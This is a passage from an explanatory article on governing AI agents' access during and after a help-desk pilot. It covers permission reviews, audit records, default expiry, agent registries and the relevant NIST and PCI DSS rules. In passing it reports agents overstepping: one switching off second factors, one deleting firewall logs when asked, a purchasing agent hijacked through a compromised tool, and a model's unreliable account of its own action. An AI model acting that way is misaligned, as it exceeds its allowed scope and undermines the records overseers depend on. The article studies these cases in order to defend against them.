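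The table applies this method to the broad role from the original trial. The counts are invented and leave out everything the nightly script did.

| Permission | Uses in 42 days | Decision based on use alone | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset an employee's password | 540 | Keep | Keep |
| Make someone sign in again after they lose a phone | 0 | Remove | Keep, since this is rare but urgent |
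| Create an account | 1 | Keep | Remove, since staff can do it |
| Switch off someone's second factor | 3 | Keep | Remove, and find out why the agent did it |
| Appoint an administrator | 0 | Remove | Remove |

Judging access by use alone gives the wrong answer in three of the five rows. I chose the rows to show the possible errors, so three in five isn't an estimate of how often the method fails. The rows do show that someone who understands the job still has to decide what the agent should be able to do, because a log only records what it did.

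The most common error is likely to be removing a permission that the agent needs only occasionally. If the agent uses a permission once every 90 days and the company looks at a randomly chosen 30-day period, there is a two in three chance that the period won't include the day of use and the company will miss the permission.

Few tasks are that regular. If the agent uses the permission at random times, once every 90 days on average, the chance of seeing no use in *d* days is e^(−*d*/90).

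| Days of logs | Chance of missing a permission used exactly every 90 days | Chance if it's used at random, once per 90 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 67% | 72% |
| 42 | 53% | 63% |
| 90 | 0% | 37% |
| 180 | 0% | 14% |
| 270 | 0% | 5% |

A six-week trial would more often than not miss a permission that an agent uses once a quarter. If the agent has ten such permissions and uses them on unrelated dates, 30 days of logs will miss between six and seven of them on average.

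Longer logs help, but they can't cover more time than the pilot lasts. The owner can partly make up for this by listing tasks that recur every quarter or year. The company can also make mistaken removals easy to reverse by recording what it removed and having someone available to restore it. A missed permission then delays one request, and a 30-day period may be good enough for anything that isn't urgent. NIST makes a similar exception in its catalogue of security controls, where accounts of last resort, such as those used when the network is down, have no automatic disabling date.

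Permissions can also be restored too readily. AWS warns against expanding an agent's permissions after each access error without checking whether the agent should have attempted the action. If nobody revokes these additions, the agent gradually gets its broad role back.

For a rejected agent, the company can skip this analysis and remove everything on the day of the decision.

### What an audit has to show

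An auditor should be able to trace any of the agent's actions to a person's decision. For Maria's password reset, the auditor needs four records: the approval of the trial, the log entry showing who assigned the role, the log entry for the reset, and Maria's email requesting it.

The first three records are ordinary practice. NIST's catalogue includes controls that require approval for new accounts, automatically record every change to an account, and log the use of privileged functions. The fourth, which connects the action to whoever asked for it, is harder to get for agents. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an organisation can tie an agent's actions to a human authorisation, and how agents could log their actions and intent in a verifiable, tamper-proof way.

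Logs of an agent's stated intent deserve less weight because a model's explanation of its own action may be wrong, as in the PocketOS case. For the password reset, the email from Maria is better evidence than the agent's explanation.

An agent with broad permissions may also be able to damage the records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can write to nearly every file. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete them.

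People can also put the records at risk. NIST's catalogue says that staff who administer access shouldn't also administer the audit functions. Those duties are hard to separate in an IT department of two, but the company could send copies of the log to a system that neither employee can change.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that agents can produce enormous logs with a lot of repetition. An auditor reviewing the help-desk agent's access needs only the records of a few permission changes, the 540 resets and the emails that prompted them. The company could keep those records for years and delete the model's working text much sooner.

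Even good records don't replace a review. In another of the agencies' invented scenarios, a company uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To reduce friction, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust this agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges through it. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert.

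An auditor might not notice the attack for some time, because the log shows a trusted agent doing what its permissions allow. A reviewer who asked why a purchasing agent could alter contracts might have removed that permission before the attack. But if the attack came one month after deployment and the first review came after three, only narrower access from the start would have helped.

### Ending access by default

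Quarterly reviews come too late for a six-week trial, so the company should make the decision about access part of the trial. All of the pilot's access should end on day 42 by default. If the company wants to keep the agent, someone should request production access as though the agent had never had any.

A fresh request is better than an extension because the IT manager starts from an empty list and has to justify each permission he adds. Under an extension, the agent keeps its permissions unless someone argues for removing them.

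On day 28 of a pilot, for example, the administrator could compare the permissions the agent has with the ones it has used. On day 35, the IT manager and the head of security could decide whether to adopt the agent, change it or stop. That would leave a week to approve production access, which would start when the pilot's access ends. If the company wants to change the agent and test it again, it starts a new pilot with its own end date.

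If approval takes longer than a week, the agent can stop while staff handle the requests, or the company can allow one extension of up to two weeks without any new permissions. The limit of one extension is important because a team that expects trouble getting production access would otherwise have a reason to keep calling its agent a pilot.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and evaluating it continuously to decide when to expand or reduce its access. Under this approach, the help-desk agent could spend the first two weeks drafting password resets for staff to carry out. It could then reset passwords itself for the 20 employees in the trial, and for all 400 only after the company adopts it.

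This order is safer than starting with a broad role and narrowing it later, because people complain when an agent has too little access but not when it has too much.

### A record for the help-desk agent

The decision is easier to make, and to check afterwards, if the company starts a record before the agent gets any access. The example below is for the rebuilt version of the trial, which begins on 5 October 2026. In this version, the agent has its own service account and a narrow role, and the company adopts the agent.

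| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The IT manager; the administrator if he is away or leaves |
| Purpose | Test whether an agent gets employees back to work faster after a forgotten password |
| Approver | The head of security, on 1 October |
| Permissions | Helpdesk Administrator role on the agent's own service account; read access to the help-desk mailbox and the help-desk guides |
| Excluded | Creating accounts, changing roles, switching off a second factor |
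| End date | The end of 15 November (day 42), for all permissions |
| Evidence of use | 600 requests: 540 resets, 12 unusual requests sent to a person, 48 requests for something else |
| Decision | 8 November: adopt for all 400 employees, with a separate request for production access |
| Proof of removal | 16 November: the directory lists no role for the pilot's account; a test reset and an attempt to read the mailbox with the pilot's access both fail; a search of the log finds no accounts or keys that the agent created |

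The approver should be someone other than the owner, because the owner wants the trial to succeed. A named deputy matters because the owner may leave. The list of exclusions gives reviewers something to check even if they don't know what a Helpdesk Administrator can do.

The last field is probably the most neglected. A note reading "access removed" shows only that someone believed it was. A failed attempt to use the access is better evidence, but it covers only the route tested, so the record also needs the directory's list of roles and the results of a search for accounts the agent created. This proof is needed even though the company adopted the agent, because the agent could have a new, narrow role and still have its old access.

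The record belongs in a central list of agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this a trusted registry and recommend comparing it periodically with the agents that are running. Suppose the registry lists 50 agents, the company finds 54 running, and 47 appear on both lists. The company should check whether the three registered agents that aren't running still have access, and it has to find out who connected the seven unregistered ones.

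The agencies also recommend refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry. Removing an entry would then cut off the agent, which would make the registry much harder to ignore. But the rule depends on each agent having its own identity. In the original trial, the registry might have listed the nightly script's account as legitimate, and the agent would have passed the check by using that account.

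### Which official rules are binding

Most official advice on agents is not binding, and the binding rules on access were not written with agents in mind. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), announced the six agencies' guidance on 1 May and summarised one recommendation as not giving agents broad or unrestricted access. The guidance includes a disclaimer that its material is general, and it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, this advice rules out the help-desk agent, because anyone who can reset a password can take over an account.

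US federal agencies must select controls for their systems from NIST's control catalogue. Other organisations can adopt it by choice or accept it in a contract. Under NIST's controls, an organisation periodically reviews accounts and privileges, and removes any privileges it can't confirm are needed. It also notifies the people who manage accounts when an account is no longer required, a step that was missing at the end of the help-desk trial.

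The catalogue leaves nearly all of the time limits to the organisation. TAMU-CC's *AC-2(3) Account Management*, a policy at Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, for example, requires an account to be disabled within 24 hours if it has expired, no longer belongs to anyone, breaks university policy or has been inactive for 180 days. A pilot agent's account with an end date would be disabled within a day of that date. The inactivity rule would take about six months, and it would never apply to an account that a nightly script keeps active.

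PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, binds organisations that handle card data, mainly through their contracts with banks and card companies. It would apply to the help-desk company only if the agent's access affected systems that handle card data. An administrator role over the whole directory might well affect those systems.

PCI DSS requires organisations to review users' accounts at least every six months, according to the text reproduced on myctrl.tools, but lets them set the interval for application and system accounts through a risk analysis. Under WithPCI's *7.2.5.1 All access by application and system accounts and related access privileges*, the access must remain appropriate for the account's function, someone must deal with any access that isn't, and management must acknowledge the result. BDO's *PCI DSS V4.0 Targeted Risk Analysis* lists this rule as applying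 to all organisations under the standard from 31 March 2025.

Even a company that follows the rule could easily miss a pilot while it is running. If the company reviews application accounts once a year, a 42-day pilot that starts on a random date has about a 12% chance of overlapping with a review. If it reviews them every six months, the chance is 23%. The rule is more useful for finding accounts that remain after a pilot ends.

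PCI DSS also requires least privilege for application accounts. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 7.2.5* paraphrases the accompanying guidance, which suggests keeping these accounts out of administrator groups. A role with a harmless name can still be administrative, because the PCI Security Standards Council, which publishes the standard, considers an account administrative if it can create or edit other accounts that perform administrative tasks. The role in the original trial meets that definition.

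NIST is working on two projects that deal with agents directly. The first is the concept paper, in which Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST eventually wants to publish a practice guide with worked examples. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, still describes a potential project and invites comments on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the page now uses in place of "AI".)

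The other project adapts the control catalogue to AI. NIST plans separate guidelines for single agents and for systems of several agents, both in the last of five publications, and expects to finish the series in 2027 (NIST, 2026). Until then, organisations that have to follow the catalogue must work out for themselves how controls written for ordinary accounts apply to agents.

| Text | What it covers | Whom it binds |
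|---|---|---|
| Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners | A registry, phased access, logs of changes to privileges | Nobody |
| NIST's control catalogue | Approvals, periodic reviews, automatic disabling, logs | US federal agencies, and others that accept it by contract |
| PCI DSS | Least privilege and periodic reviews for application accounts | Organisations that handle card data |
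| Booth and colleagues' concept paper | Questions about agents' identity and authority | Nobody |
| NIST's planned guidelines for agents | How to apply the control catalogue to agents | Nobody yet |

There is at least broad agreement on the direction. The second Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI safety research published in July 2026, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents, which is advisory like the agencies' guidance, lists ten principles, starting with least privilege, traceable identity and auditability. According to the companion report, the evidence and practices behind these principles vary considerably in maturity.

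### When there are too many agents to review

Reviews become harder to do properly as the number of agents grows. A company with 1,000 agents and four grants per agent has to make 16,000 decisions a year if it reviews them quarterly. If a proper decision takes 20 minutes, including a call to the owner, the reviews take about 5,300 hours a year, or roughly the full-time work of three people, so the company will be tempted to spend 18 seconds on each decision instead.

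The organisation can greatly reduce its review work by reviewing only the dangerous grants frequently. If 50 of the agents can change other people's access, reviewing those quarterly and the others once a year takes 4,600 decisions, a little less than one person's work. SC Media suggests different schedules for different kinds of agents, and the PCI DSS rule on application accounts allows this if the organisation's risk analysis supports it. Pilots with a firm end date hardly need periodic reviews, since their access will end before most reviewers get to it.

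If the gate between pilot and production is strict, people may go around it. Most employees in Delinea's survey had done so at some point. An unregistered agent has no recorded owner or end date, and no review covers it.

This can make a stricter gate worse overall. Suppose that 10% of pilots leave access behind under a light gate, compared with 2% under a strict one and 50% of those that nobody registers. These figures are invented. If everyone registers under the light gate, the strict gate does more harm than good once it drives more than one pilot in six outside the process:

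2% × (1 − *u*) + 50% × *u* = 10%, so *u* = 1/6

where *u* is the share of pilots that go unregistered. The real numbers will differ from company to company, but unregistered pilots have so much weight in this sum that even a modest amount of evasion can cancel out the benefit.

NIST says of consumer tools that the "secure path" also has to be the "easy path", or people will keep sharing their passwords with agents. The same is probably true at work. A company could approve a pilot within a day if the agent uses a ready-made narrow role, has a named owner and loses its access after six weeks. It could save the slow approval for agents that need to change accounts, roles or security settings. The help-desk agent would still need the slow approval because it resets passwords, but an agent that only reads the help-desk guides and drafts replies could start the next morning.
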